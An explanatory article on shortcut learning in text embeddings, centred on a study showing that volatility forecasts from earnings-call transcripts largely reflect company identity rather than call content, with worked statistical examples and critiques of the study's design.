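# Shortcut learning in text embeddings: when company identity drives predictions instead of content, and how to test for it

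## Embeddings, predictors and shortcuts

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Researchers convert a company's documents into embeddings and train a second model on them to predict, for instance, how sharply the company's share price will move. These predictions can be accurate while relying little on the documents' content, because an embedding usually carries traces of the company behind the text. If companies differ steadily in the quantity being predicted, the second model can predict it well just by recognising the company. *Same Company, Same Signal* (Yu, Liu and He, 2025) reported this pattern for transcripts of companies' calls with investors.

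### From text to vector

Texts vary in length, but most statistical models need inputs of one size. An embedding model solves this by mapping a word, a sentence or a long passage to a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) lists OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with 3,072 dimensions and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 4,096. The information is in the point's position relative to other points, and a single coordinate rarely means anything to a person.

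Developers usually train a text embedding model in two stages, as *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) describes. They first train it on a large collection of text pairs so that it places the two texts in each pair near each other (a contrastive objective). They then fine-tune it on labelled tasks, such as finding the passage that answers a query or sorting documents into classes. Which texts the model treats as similar therefore depends entirely on its training task, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out. Neither stage includes a step that removes traces of who wrote the text.

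The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products of matching coordinates are 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Both vectors have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For a and c = (4, −3), the products are 12 and −12, so the similarity is 0, which means the vectors are at a right angle. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as a but points the same way, so their similarity is 1, because cosine similarity ignores length. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1, the lowest possible value.

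In practice, embeddings use only a small part of that scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that related texts typically produce similarities within a band 0.05 to 0.10 wide, even when they express opposite sentiments. Sentences announcing a rise and a fall in profits may therefore lie close together, and a similarity of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how other pairs score under the same model.

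### Training a predictor

Embeddings can be used to compare texts or as input to another model, called the predictor. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) lists this second use as semantic encoding. The predictor is often small. Yu and colleagues, for example, used a two-layer neural network.

The embedding model can stay frozen during training. The researcher computes each document's vector once, stores it with the known outcome, and then adjusts only the predictor's weights, in many small steps, to bring its outputs closer to the outcomes. The predictor receives only the vector, not the words. It can use any information in the vector, including the company's identity, and training makes it rely more on whatever information lowers its error.

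A common measure of that error is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between each true value y and its forecast ŷ, averaged over all n documents.

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Forecasts of 3 and 5 for true values of 2 and 5 give a mean squared error (MSE) of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Because errors are squared, a single error of 4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 1. Researchers report the MSE on a test set of documents that were not used in training. Since the MSE depends on the units and spread of the target, it should be compared with the MSE of a simpler method.

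### Earnings calls and volatility

An earnings call is a conference call in which a company's top managers, usually the chief executive and chief financial officer, present the latest results to analysts and investors and then take questions. Most calls take place right after the company releases its results, according to *Earnings*, a Baruch College library guide. The calls are not mandatory, according to *What Is Earnings Season?* by FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, and companies usually publish their results before the stock market opens or after it closes. A ticker is the short code for a company's shares, such as TSLA for Tesla, but Yu and colleagues use "ticker" to mean the company itself.

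Volatility measures how widely a share's price swings. Researchers calculate it from daily returns. If a share closes at 50 one day and 52 the next, its return is 2/50, or 0.04. For post-earnings volatility, they take the logarithm of the standard deviation of daily returns over a window that begins with the release of the results, usually 3, 7, 15 or 30 days long.

Suppose one share returns 0.01, −0.01 and 0 over three days. The standard deviation is about 0.008, and its natural logarithm is −4.8. Another share returns 0.08, −0.04 and −0.01, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.051 and a logarithm of −3.0. The second share is more volatile. A forecast of volatility is a forecast of risk, because the figure does not depend on whether the share's owners gained or lost money.

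### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. They distinguish shortcuts from other rules by testing on different kinds of data. Many rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples from the same source, called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, which a random split of one dataset provides. Shortcuts work on both but fail on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training set, while the intended solution still works there.

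An i.i.d. test therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, since both pass it. The training data don't determine which rule people intended either, because that depends on what they want the score to be evidence of.

Geirhos and colleagues list the Clever Hans effect among the older names for shortcut learning. Hans was a horse that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century. The horse appeared to read, count and do sums, and tapped out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance. When Hans had to tap out a number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present knew it. In tests with large blinders, 89% of his answers were correct when he could see the questioner and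 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unintentionally gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped.

The horse Clever Hans gave the right answers by the wrong method, following cues from his questioner. More of the usual demonstrations would not have exposed this, because the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst had to arrange trials in which the cue did not indicate the correct answer.

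### A lookup table that forecasts well

A model can use company identity as a shortcut, much as Clever Hans used the questioner's head movements. In an invented example, three companies have four reports each, and the target is the standard deviation of daily returns after each report, in per cent (without the logarithm, to keep the numbers readable).

| Company | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Average of reports 1–3 | Report 4 (test) |
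|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| C | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Reports 1 to 3 are the training data, and report 4 is the test. For a method that ignores both the company and the text, the best forecast is the overall training average, 3.0, every time. It misses by 1.9, 0.8 and 2.8, for an MSE of 4.03. A lookup table with one average per company forecasts 1.0, 2.0 and 6.0, and misses by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Its MSE is 0.03, more than 99% lower, even though it uses no text from the reports.

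If the embeddings of A's reports lie close together, with B's in another region and C's in a third, a predictor trained on them can reproduce the table by learning one output per region. A researcher who sees the test score might conclude that the reports contain news about future risk, when the predictor has used them only to identify the company. This mistake is hard to spot from the score, because a predictor that used the news in each report to forecast all three test values perfectly would improve on the table by only 0.03, compared with the 4.00 that the table had already gained.

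The difference shows when a company changes. Suppose B takes on heavy debt and announces it in its fifth report, and the target jumps to 5.0. The table still predicts about 2, for a squared error of about 9. The table also has no row for a new company D.

The pattern is plausible, though real data are less tidy. Yu and colleagues plotted three-day volatility after 20 earnings releases each for Johnson & Johnson, Visa and Tesla, and found markedly different distributions.

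### Leakage, memory and overfitting

Several other faults also make a predictor look better than it is, and the identity shortcut is easy to mistake for one of them.

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as information about the target that is in the data but that the modeller could not legitimately have. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs to treat it. Taking these drugs reveals the diagnosis. A company's name does not count as leakage under this definition, because forecasters know it well before the outcome and are entitled to use it.

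The border is not sharp, however, because Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when training and test samples come from the same people or units, unless the scientific claim is about data with that same dependence. In the toy case, there is no such leakage if the claim is only about forecasting A, B and C next quarter, but there is if the claim is about companies in general, because the test covered only those three. The claim that the *content* of the reports drives the forecast can still be false in either case.

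A separate problem is that a language model's "forecast" for a past date may be recall, because its training text includes news written after the events. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked the language model Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's share price went up or down on 29 July 2020, giving it only the company's name, the ticker and the date. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares had then traded up by roughly 318%. Across the companies in the study, such recall fell to almost nothing for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

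*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the value of this kind of hindsight by scoring each year's news headlines twice, once with a model whose data stopped the year before and once with the latest version. For one family of models, the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65 with the latest version.

Memory and the identity shortcut look alike because a company's name can trigger both. Memory is the language model's knowledge of what happened to a company, such as Kodak, on a particular day, and it exists before any predictor is trained. The predictor learns the shortcut from the researcher's own training set, by associating each company with what usually happens to it. Testing only on dates after the language model's cutoff removes the memory but leaves the shortcut as effective as before. An embedding model built from a large language model could in principle have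 both problems.

Ordinary overfitting is easier to catch than a shortcut. An overfitted predictor has learned accidents of the training examples and does badly on fresh ones from the same source. In the toy case, it might link each of the nine training values to a quirk of wording in that one report, giving zero training error but no useful forecast for report 4. The lookup table has a training error of only about 0.01 and still does well on the test. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting by this ability to pass an i.i.d. test. Measuring error on held-out documents, the usual guard against overfitting, therefore doesn't reveal an identity shortcut if those documents come from the same companies. More data alone doesn't solve the problem either, since shortcut opportunities persist in very large datasets. A hundred more reports from A, B and C, with the same steady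 targets, would only make the three averages more exact.

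## The earnings-call study: company identity against transcript content

In the invented example of companies A, B and C, the text of the reports added almost nothing to the predictions from a table of company averages. Yu and colleagues made the same comparison with real earnings calls. They were testing an assumption behind much earlier work, that what managers say on a call helps forecast how much the share price will swing afterwards. The assumption is reasonable. *Learning from Earnings Calls*, which presents one such forecasting model, cites empirical research that found signals about future market risk in the content of calls, but notes that they are spread thinly through very long transcripts.

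Models built on this assumption have become complex. *ECC Analyzer* (2024) describes one that cuts a transcript into chunks, summarises them with a language model, searches for the key sentences, converts these into embeddings and combines them with features from the audio recording. The paper evaluates the model by the MSE of its volatility forecasts over the usual four windows, from 3 to 30 days.

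### Ninety companies over twenty quarters

Testing whether such a model uses the news in a call or only recognises the company requires several calls from each company, and the older benchmarks have only about two. Yu and colleagues therefore built a new dataset, DEC, with 1,800 calls, made up of 20 consecutive quarterly calls from each of 90 companies on the US market between 2019 and 2023. The companies come from 11 sectors, such as technology, utilities and energy, and each was among the ten largest holdings of a fund that tracks its sector. The researchers considered 110 companies but excluded 20 that lacked a full run of calls, price data or the time of day at which their results came out. The remaining companies are large and established, so their volatility is probably steadier than that of small or young companies, and a company average may forecast it better on DEC than elsewhere.

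The time of day when a company publishes its results matters because it determines when the volatility window should start. The retailer Target published its results at 8 a.m. on 15 November 2017, before the market opened, so investors could trade on them that day. The correct three-day window, 15 to 17 November, gives a log volatility of −2.726. An older dataset started the window a day later, missed the first reaction and recorded −3.703. Because the scale is logarithmic, the correct spread of returns is about 2.7 times the recorded one. Prices typically move more on the first day after the results than on the days around it, and most of the releases in the older datasets came before the market opened.

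For results released on day t, the formula for log volatility is

v = log √( Σᵢ (rₜ₊ᵢ − r̄)² ), with i running from 0 to τ

where rₜ₊ᵢ is the share's return on day t + i, r̄ is the average return over the window, and τ is the window's length. The formula as printed lacks the division by the number of days that a standard deviation needs, although the prompts in the same paper define the target as the logarithm of the standard deviation. The omission doesn't change which method forecasts best, because the division would shift every value for a given window by the same constant.

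On this scale, an MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, so such a forecast typically puts the spread of returns too high or too low by a factor of about 1.65 (e^0.5).

### From transcript to forecast

Yu and colleagues embedded the full transcripts with three models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Google's text-embedding-005 (which they label Gecko) and Voyage-Finance-2, which is specialised for financial text. They left Voyage out of their main comparison on DEC because it had performed poorly on the older datasets, and put its results in an appendix.

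They also tried to concentrate the relevant content before embedding it, by having two large language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrite each transcript in two ways. In one prompt, they asked for a summary of the financial results, management's comments and operations. In the other, which they call task-specific, they explained that the goal was to forecast volatility and asked for cues in the call and the reasons each might matter. They suggested looking for earnings surprises, changes in the company's own forecasts and the managers' tone. They then embedded the four resulting texts with the OpenAI model, so the main comparison has six transcript embeddings.

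The predictor for all six was the same two-layer network, with 512 hidden units. For each quarter under test, it used data from all earlier quarters, split at random into two-thirds for training and one-third for validation. This gave it 720 earlier calls for the first quarter of 2021 and 1,710 for the last quarter of 2023. The main results cover only 2021 through 2023, because the companies had little earlier history to learn from in 2019 and 2020.

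In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini forecast volatility directly, without embeddings or a network. Their prompt contained the current transcript and the company's eight previous transcripts, along with the volatility that followed each of those eight.

### Two averages and two kinds of random vector

The simplest baselines need no training. Post-earnings volatility (PEV) is the mean volatility after all earlier calls by all companies. Same-ticker post-earnings volatility (STPEV) uses only earlier calls by the same company, so it is the lookup table from the invented example, updated every quarter. For the first quarter of 2021, PEV averages 720 values and gives all 90 companies the same forecast, while STPEV averages eight values per company and gives each its own.

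A network could perform worse than STPEV even with informative input, if it used that input badly. Yu and colleagues therefore also replaced the transcript embeddings with random numbers, keeping the network and its training unchanged. In Random(Ticker), all of a company's calls share one random vector. The vector contains no text and no information about the company's industry or size, but the network can learn which output goes with each vector. In Random(All), every call has a new random vector, so the network cannot connect one call with another and can do no better than forecast something close to the overall average.

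### Random vectors score like transcripts

The table gives the MSE for each year, averaged over the four quarters and the four windows.

| Method | Company identity | Transcript text | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPEV | yes | no | 0.240 | 0.275 | 0.242 | 0.252 |
| Gemini, summary | yes | yes | 0.249 | 0.287 | 0.243 | 0.260 |
| Gemini, task-specific | yes | yes | 0.255 | 0.279 | 0.246 | 0.260 |
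| GPT-4o, task-specific | yes | yes | 0.255 | 0.284 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI, full transcript | yes | yes | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.257 | 0.263 |
| Random(Ticker) | yes | no | 0.275 | 0.279 | 0.242 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o, summary | yes | yes | 0.262 | 0.295 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| Gecko, full transcript | yes | yes | 0.268 | 0.298 | 0.242 | 0.269 |
| PEV | no | no | 0.295 | 0.333 | 0.295 | 0.307 |
| Random(All) | no | no | 0.319 | 0.343 | 0.307 | 0.323 |
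| Gemini, direct forecast | yes | yes | 0.354 | 0.357 | 0.305 | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o, direct forecast | yes | yes | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.318 | 0.345 |

STPEV has the lowest error, 0.252. The six transcript embeddings range from 0.260 to 0.269. Random(Ticker), which uses a random identifier for each company instead of the transcript, is in the middle of that range at 0.265, so the identifier was about as useful to the network as an embedding of the whole call. The two methods without company identity are clearly worse, at 0.307 and 0.323.

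Random(Ticker) and STPEV use the same information, but Random(Ticker) does 0.013 worse because its network has to learn the company averages that STPEV calculates directly. The transcript models presumably lose a similar amount this way, so STPEV beating them is only weak evidence that the text doesn't help. Random(Ticker) is a fairer comparison because it uses the same network as the transcript models. It scores 0.265, and the six transcript embeddings average 0.264.

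In 2021 all six transcript embeddings beat Random(Ticker), but by 2023 none beat it by more than a rounding error. Over that time each company's history grew from 8 calls to 19, which gave the network more examples from which to learn each company's identifier. The transcripts may have helped when histories were short, for instance because companies in the same industry use similar language, and longer histories then made that help unnecessary.

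The averages also hide a large difference between windows. If the quarterly results are averaged separately for each window, STPEV's error is 0.54 for three days and 0.10 for thirty. Company identity matters far more over the longer window, where STPEV's error is 33% below PEV's, compared with 9% over three days. The content of a call should help most in the three-day window, because the first reaction to the earnings results weighs most there. But the transcript embeddings have errors between 0.540 and 0.558 in that window, all above the 0.539 of both STPEV and Random(Ticker).

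The direct forecasts did worst, although the prompt included the company's past volatility. For the first quarter of 2021, the eight values in the prompt were the same eight that STPEV averages. STPEV's error in that quarter was 0.156, compared with 0.273 for Gemini and 0.306 for GPT-4o. Averaging the eight values without using the transcripts would therefore have given both language models a much lower error.

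### Forecasts that follow the company average

Two methods can have the same error but make different forecasts, so similar errors alone don't show that the transcript models work like STPEV. Yu and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts themselves using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

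STPEV's forecasts have an average correlation of 0.847 over the three years with those of the models with company identity. This average includes Random(Ticker) and the six transcript embeddings. The correlation with Random(All)'s forecasts is 0.183 in 2021, 0.007 in 2022 and 0.004 in 2023.

The yearly averages in the appendix are wrong, though correcting them doesn't change the overall pattern. Those for 2021 and 2022 repeat the coefficient for the first quarter of the following year, and those for 2023 repeat the coefficient for that year's last quarter. Averaging the printed quarters lowers the overall correlation from 0.847 to about 0.82. It also removes the odd value of 0.183 for Random(All), whose 2021 quarters average about 0.04.

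A correlation of 0.82 means that a straight-line relation with STPEV accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the forecasts (0.82² ≈ 0.67). The remaining third should not be credited to the content of the calls by default, because a network can evidently depart from the company average just by not having learned it well. The vectors in Random(Ticker) contain only company identity, yet its quarterly correlations with STPEV average 0.61 in 2021, lower than those of any transcript embedding, and reach 0.93 in 2023.

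A high correlation also does not prove that content plays no part. Companies differ so much in their usual volatility that any reasonable set of forecasts will mostly reflect those differences. Forecasts from a model that recognised the company and then made a small, correct adjustment for the news in the call would also correlate strongly with STPEV. The correlation shows that the forecasts mostly follow company averages, but the evidence that departing from those averages brought no visible benefit comes from the error table.

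### The conclusion, and what the design leaves open

Yu and colleagues conclude that transcript embeddings, as researchers commonly use them, mainly reflect the company's identity. They argue that this leads the predictor to approximate the company's past volatility and overshadows whatever the content contributes. They also cite evidence that calls from the same company are more similar to each other than calls in general are.

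Yu and colleagues' published conclusion is about embeddings and leaves open whether the calls themselves contain useful news. They write that the content "remains underexploited", whereas their December 2024 preprint called it "plausibly not useful". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because one type of network failed to find a signal but another method might succeed. They suggest comparing the company's results with what analysts had expected, since a profit of any size is only news relative to expectations. They also suggest extracting figures such as earnings per share from the transcript and using them directly, because embeddings tend to capture wording better than numbers.

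Each result comes from a single training run with a single random seed. Another run would start from different weights and give somewhat different errors, but the paper doesn't measure how much they vary. The Voyage results suggest that the variation can be large. Voyage's error was 0.241 in the last quarter of 2022, 0.550 in the next quarter and 0.283 in the one after that, while STPEV's stayed between 0.239 and 0.278. Differences of 0.005 among the transcript embeddings and Random(Ticker) are therefore too small to rank them. The gap of about 0.05 between the methods with company identity and those without is more convincing because it recurs every year.

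Training was also short. With batches of 32 calls and at most ten passes through the data, the network updated its weights no more than 150 times for the first quarter of 2021 and about 360 times for the last quarter of 2023. A network trained this briefly will probably rely on the most obvious pattern in its input, and company identity is an obvious one. A subtle signal in the content might need more data or longer training. The validation set could not reveal this reliance on identity because its calls came from the same companies.

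The prompts for the summaries name the company, so a summary may repeat the name and make identity even easier to find in the embedding. The language model may also draw on information about the company from its training data, and the version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, after the last call in DEC. Four of the six transcript embeddings use these summaries. The other two come straight from the full transcripts and score about the same, so the prompts can't be the main reason for the result. Any information about later events in the training data should also have helped the summaries beat STPEV, but they did not beat it.

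Yu and colleagues did not mask names in the transcripts, so the study can't show whether identity enters through the company's name, its products or its managers' habits of speech. They also did not hold out any companies. All 90 appear in every test quarter and in the training data before it, so the results don't show how well a transcript model would do on a company it wasn't trained on.

They also did not score forecasts within companies. The reported errors pool all 90 companies, so a model can do well by predicting larger swings for Tesla than for Johnson & Johnson every quarter, even if it never identifies which Tesla calls precede unusually large swings. Comparison with STPEV partly addresses this, since a model can beat STPEV by a wide margin only by forecasting how a company will depart from its own average. But errors in learning those averages could hide a small skill of that kind.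 Correlating forecasts with outcomes separately for each company would have measured it directly.

### Where the averages lose

The tables don't fully support the abstract, where Yu and colleagues write that PEV and STPEV "surpass all transcripts-based models" on DEC and on the older benchmarks. The claim is wrong for PEV, because all six transcript embeddings in the main comparison beat it in each of the three years. STPEV has a lower error than every transcript model over 2021 to 2023 as a whole, but the appendix shows exceptions in single years.

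One of them is Voyage, the embedding model that the main table omits. Its error in 2022 was 0.264, against 0.275 for STPEV, and it was lower in three of the four quarters. But its error was 0.355 in 2021 and 0.326 in 2023, so its performance looks erratic and the 2022 result may be luck.

The results for 2020 are harder to dismiss. All six main transcript embeddings beat both averages that year, with errors between 0.414 and 0.453, against 0.457 for PEV and 0.459 for STPEV. The clearest case is the second quarter:

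| Method | MSE, second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Six transcript embeddings | 0.294 to 0.358 |
| PEV | 0.381 |
| Random(All) | 0.393 |
| Random(Ticker) | 0.437 |
| STPEV | 0.438 |

STPEV had only five past values per company at that point, and one of them probably reflected the market crash of March 2020, so its weakness is easy to explain. But the transcript embeddings also beat PEV and Random(All), which don't depend on company histories. Something in the text apparently helped the network during the pandemic, perhaps news about how the pandemic was affecting each company, or perhaps just the company's industry, which can be inferred from a transcript but not from a random vector. We can't tell which from a single run in a single quarter, but this result is the best hint in the study that transcripts can offer more than company identity.

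STPEV is also less accurate than a method that uses neither transcripts nor earlier earnings releases. Yu and colleagues trained several forecasting models on the share's volatility over the 22 trading days before each release. One of them, a neural network called TSMixer, had errors of 0.235 in 2021, 0.240 in 2022 and 0.262 in 2023. Its average of about 0.246 is lower than STPEV's 0.252 and the lowest of any method in the paper over those years. This doesn't contradict the abstract, whose claim covers only models that use transcripts, but it shows that STPEV is not the hardest test for a transcript model. Recent prices reflect both the company's usual volatility and the current state of the market, while a long average responds slowly when conditions change. A transcript model might therefore beat STPEV just by picking up the state of the market, which recent prices already reflect.

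The appendix also lists a version of STPEV that uses linear regression and has very low errors of 0.219 in 2019 and 0.311 in 2020. These errors are a poor guide to what anyone could have forecast at the time. In the second quarter of 2019, each company had exactly one past value, so no earlier quarter could supply training examples that paired a past value with a later outcome. The regression must therefore have been fitted to other companies' outcomes in the quarter being tested, which would have contained information about how volatile the market was about to be.

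### Stricter controls and other targets

*More Mentions, Less Information?* (2026) later applied some of the missing controls to a different source of text, Reddit posts. It tests whether embeddings of posts about a share help to forecast the share's volatility, comparing them with baselines that use only the firm's identity and with a standard forecast from past volatility. It also shuffles the posts among days within the same firm and year, so that each day has posts about the right firm from the right year, but not from that day. If the forecasts are just as good after shuffling, the content of each day's own posts contributed nothing.

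On 202,145 share-day pairs, the embeddings alone explained 13% of the variance in volatility. Most of this came from the firm's identity rather than from what people wrote that day. The result supports Yu and colleagues' interpretation of their own data. The shuffle is more direct evidence than a correlation with STPEV because it removes the daily content and leaves identity in place.

However, company identity doesn't dominate every financial forecast. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) divides the power of news embeddings to predict daily returns into several components. Company identity accounts for only 4.2% of that power with one language model, 6.3% with another and 15.7% with Llama-2. The Llama-2 figure drops to 5.5% in a test restricted to news published after the model's training data ended.

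The results probably differ because a company's usual volatility persists for years, while its daily returns have hardly any steady level. A share that reliably rose more than others would attract buyers until its price caught up. Identity matters more when the target is steadier, even with the same embeddings. With Llama-2, firm identity explains 24.4% of the differences between companies in the ratio of share price to book value, again using only news published after the model's training data ends.

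## Identity, lasting attributes and new content

Recognising a company is different from knowing what kind of company it is. The random vectors in Yu and colleagues' study allow a predictor only to recognise companies, while a transcript also contains information about the kind of company and the quarter's news. Learning what carmakers have in common might help a predictor with a carmaker outside its training data, but learning to recognise Tesla would not.

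### Three kinds of information in one vector

At Northgate Air, an invented airline, the chief executive opens every call with the same greeting, and the finance chief always covers fuel, fares and fleet in that order. This quarter they announce that inspectors have grounded twelve of the airline's aircraft.

| Kind of information | Do other companies share it? | Does it recur next quarter? | Northgate's call |
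|---|---|---|---|
| Identity cue | no | yes | the name, the managers, the greeting |
| Lasting attribute | yes | yes | the vocabulary of an airline, the size of the fleet |
| New content | sometimes | no | the twelve grounded aircraft |

Identity cues occur throughout a call. Managers name the company's products, the same executives speak every quarter, often with the same analysts, and the legal warning about forward-looking statements barely changes. Yu and colleagues attribute the similarity between a company's calls to this repetitive, formulaic structure.

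Lasting attributes enter a company's text embeddings mainly through vocabulary. An airline talks about seats and jet fuel, and a bank about deposits and loan losses. In *Company Similarity using Large Language Models*, Vamvourellis, Desai and colleagues (2023) embedded the business descriptions in American companies' annual reports and could reproduce a standard industry classification from the vectors. Such attributes may also explain why a company's volatility is steady. Yu and colleagues suggest that each company's typical volatility reflects its industry, operations, size, market position and financial structure.

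New content may take up only a few sentences of a long call, and some embedding methods dilute it further. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026) splits each call into chunks of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), embeds each chunk and averages the results. The corpus has about 30 chunks per call, so news that appears in only one chunk has a weight of about 1/30 in the average. The airline vocabulary appears in nearly every chunk, so it keeps almost its full weight.

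The categories partly overlap. Several lasting attributes together can identify a company, and the sector alone narrows the 90 companies in DEC to about eight. New content can also become a lasting attribute. Heavy borrowing, for example, is new content in the quarter when a company announces it, and a lasting attribute a year later.

### Small changes between a company's reports

Similarity scores can miss what has changed even when each embedding covers only one sentence. In *Beyond Surface Similarity*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2024) compared sentences from companies' annual reports for 2018 with matching sentences from their reports for 2019. They looked for four kinds of change: stronger wording, more detail, an expected event that has now happened, and an entirely new circumstance. In one pair, JPMorgan Chase expects a new accounting rule to increase its allowance for credit losses, and a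 year later reports that it has. In another, "low" interest rates become "low or negative".

For the main test, two people labelled 370 such pairs as changed or unchanged, and a third helped settle disagreements. An embedding model should give unchanged pairs higher cosine similarity than changed ones. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unchanged pair ranks above a randomly chosen changed pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 scored 0.624, and the other five off-the-shelf models scored between 0.563 and 0.626.

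Liu and colleagues then trained a network for the task. They had a language model write two versions of each of 8,803 sentences, a plain paraphrase and one with a small change in meaning, and trained the network to place the original closer to the paraphrase. The network scored 0.710 or 0.758 on the human-labelled pairs, depending on which language model had written the examples, and at least 0.985 on held-out machine-written pairs. A shortcut may explain part of that gap. In the set of examples that produced the better network, the paraphrases averaged 30 tokens and the altered sentences 46, so length alone was often enough to tell them apart.

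These results concern cosine similarity. A small change in meaning could leave the cosine similarity almost the same and still shift the vector in a direction that a trained predictor can use. Liu and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard by choosing pairs with very similar wording. They used annual reports, not calls, and the newest model they tested dates from December 2022.

Brini's more recent encoders, trained on earnings calls, provide evidence that an embedding can represent content when its training requires it. In one test, the encoder has to match an analyst's question to the executive's answer among all the longer answers in the same call. Company identity doesn't help because every candidate comes from the same company. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. An encoder trained only to fill in masked words in general text was right 20% of the time, and the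 same encoder reached about 76% after further training on question-answer pairs. That training included up to 15 wrong answers from the same call for each question, so the encoder could not rule them out by recognising the company.

Matching answers to questions depends mostly on topic, though, and topics recur, so the test doesn't show whether an encoder can distinguish this quarter's answer about fuel costs from last quarter's.

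Brini's forecasts address that question more directly. One target is abnormal volatility, which compares a share's variance in the weeks after the call with its variance in the weeks before. This comparison removes most of the company's usual level of variance, so most of the benefit of recognising the company is lost. For abnormal volatility, the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes was near zero with text alone and 0.513 with recent prices and a few other market figures.

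Text did better on other targets. For the next quarter's earnings surprise (the change in earnings per share from a year earlier, relative to the share price), the correlation was 0.101 with text alone and 0.254 with financial data alone, but adding text to the financial data lowered it to 0.241. For next-day returns, adding text raised the correlation from 0.025 to 0.037. That gain is small but statistically significant, and it is unlikely to come from company identity, which matters little for daily returns.

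The near-zero result for abnormal volatility fits the view that text forecasts volatility mainly by revealing a company's usual level. But two design choices could also have hidden an effect of news. The post-call window starts two days after the call, when much of the reaction is over. Brini also reduced each call's vector to 32 numbers that capture the largest differences among calls. Those are probably differences between companies and industries, so the reduction may have discarded much of the new content.

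### Why recognising the company lowers the error

A simple model shows how much a predictor can gain from identity. Write the target for company c in quarter q as

y(c, q) = μ + a(c) + e(c, q)

where μ is the overall mean, a(c) is the company's steady distance from that mean, and e(c, q) is the remainder for the quarter. Let a have variance A across companies and e have variance E, with both averaging zero and all terms independent.

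A forecaster who always predicts μ misses by a + e, so the expected squared error is A + E. A forecaster who predicts the average of the company's k past values gets a right but inherits the average of k old remainders, which has variance E/k. The new remainder adds E, so the expected squared error is

E + E/k = E(1 + 1/k).

The company average predicts better when E(1 + 1/k) is smaller than A + E, which means k > E/A. The noisier the quarters are relative to the differences between companies, the more history is needed before company identity improves the prediction.

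Yu and colleagues don't estimate A or E, but their published errors allow a rough calculation. From 2021 to 2023, the company average (STPEV) had a mean error of 0.252 as k rose from 8 to 19. Over that range 1 + 1/k averages 1.08, so E is about 0.252/1.08, or 0.23. The overall average (PEV) had an error of 0.307, and subtracting E leaves about 0.07 for A. This puts the threshold E/A a little above 3, so a company average should start to have a lower error than the overall average at about four past calls.

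Earlier quarters, which were not used in the estimate, provide a check. The table shows STPEV's error minus PEV's, so a positive number means the company average did worse.

| Quarter | Past values per company (k) | Difference expected from the model | Difference in DEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, second | 1 | +0.160 | +0.149 |
| 2019, third | 2 | +0.045 | +0.005 |
| 2019, fourth | 3 | +0.007 | +0.051 |
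| 2020, first | 4 | −0.013 | +0.067 |
| 2020, second | 5 | −0.024 | +0.057 |
| 2020, third | 6 | −0.032 | −0.080 |
| 2020, fourth | 7 | −0.037 | −0.037 |

The model correctly implies that STPEV should do worse than PEV in 2019, when STPEV's error averaged 0.329 and PEV's 0.260. The model fails for the first half of 2020. The pandemic raised volatility everywhere, but an equal rise for every company would have increased the error of both averages about equally. STPEV probably did worse because the companies' usual order by volatility also changed, with some normally stable companies becoming as volatile as the rest. The model can't account for this change because it treats a(c) as fixed.

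The threshold also depends on the window. The same calculation gives an E/A of about 5 for three-day volatility and 1.7 for thirty-day volatility. Consistent with the thirty-day figure, the thirty-day company average in 2019 did worse with one past value (0.118 against 0.107) and better with two (0.105 against 0.133).

Company identity can improve a trained predictor's accuracy even below the threshold, if the predictor uses a value between the overall mean and the company average. Under this model, the best such value moves from the overall mean towards the company average by the fraction kA/(kA + E). With a single past value, that fraction is about 0.23 and the expected error is 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the overall mean and 0.46 for the past value alone.

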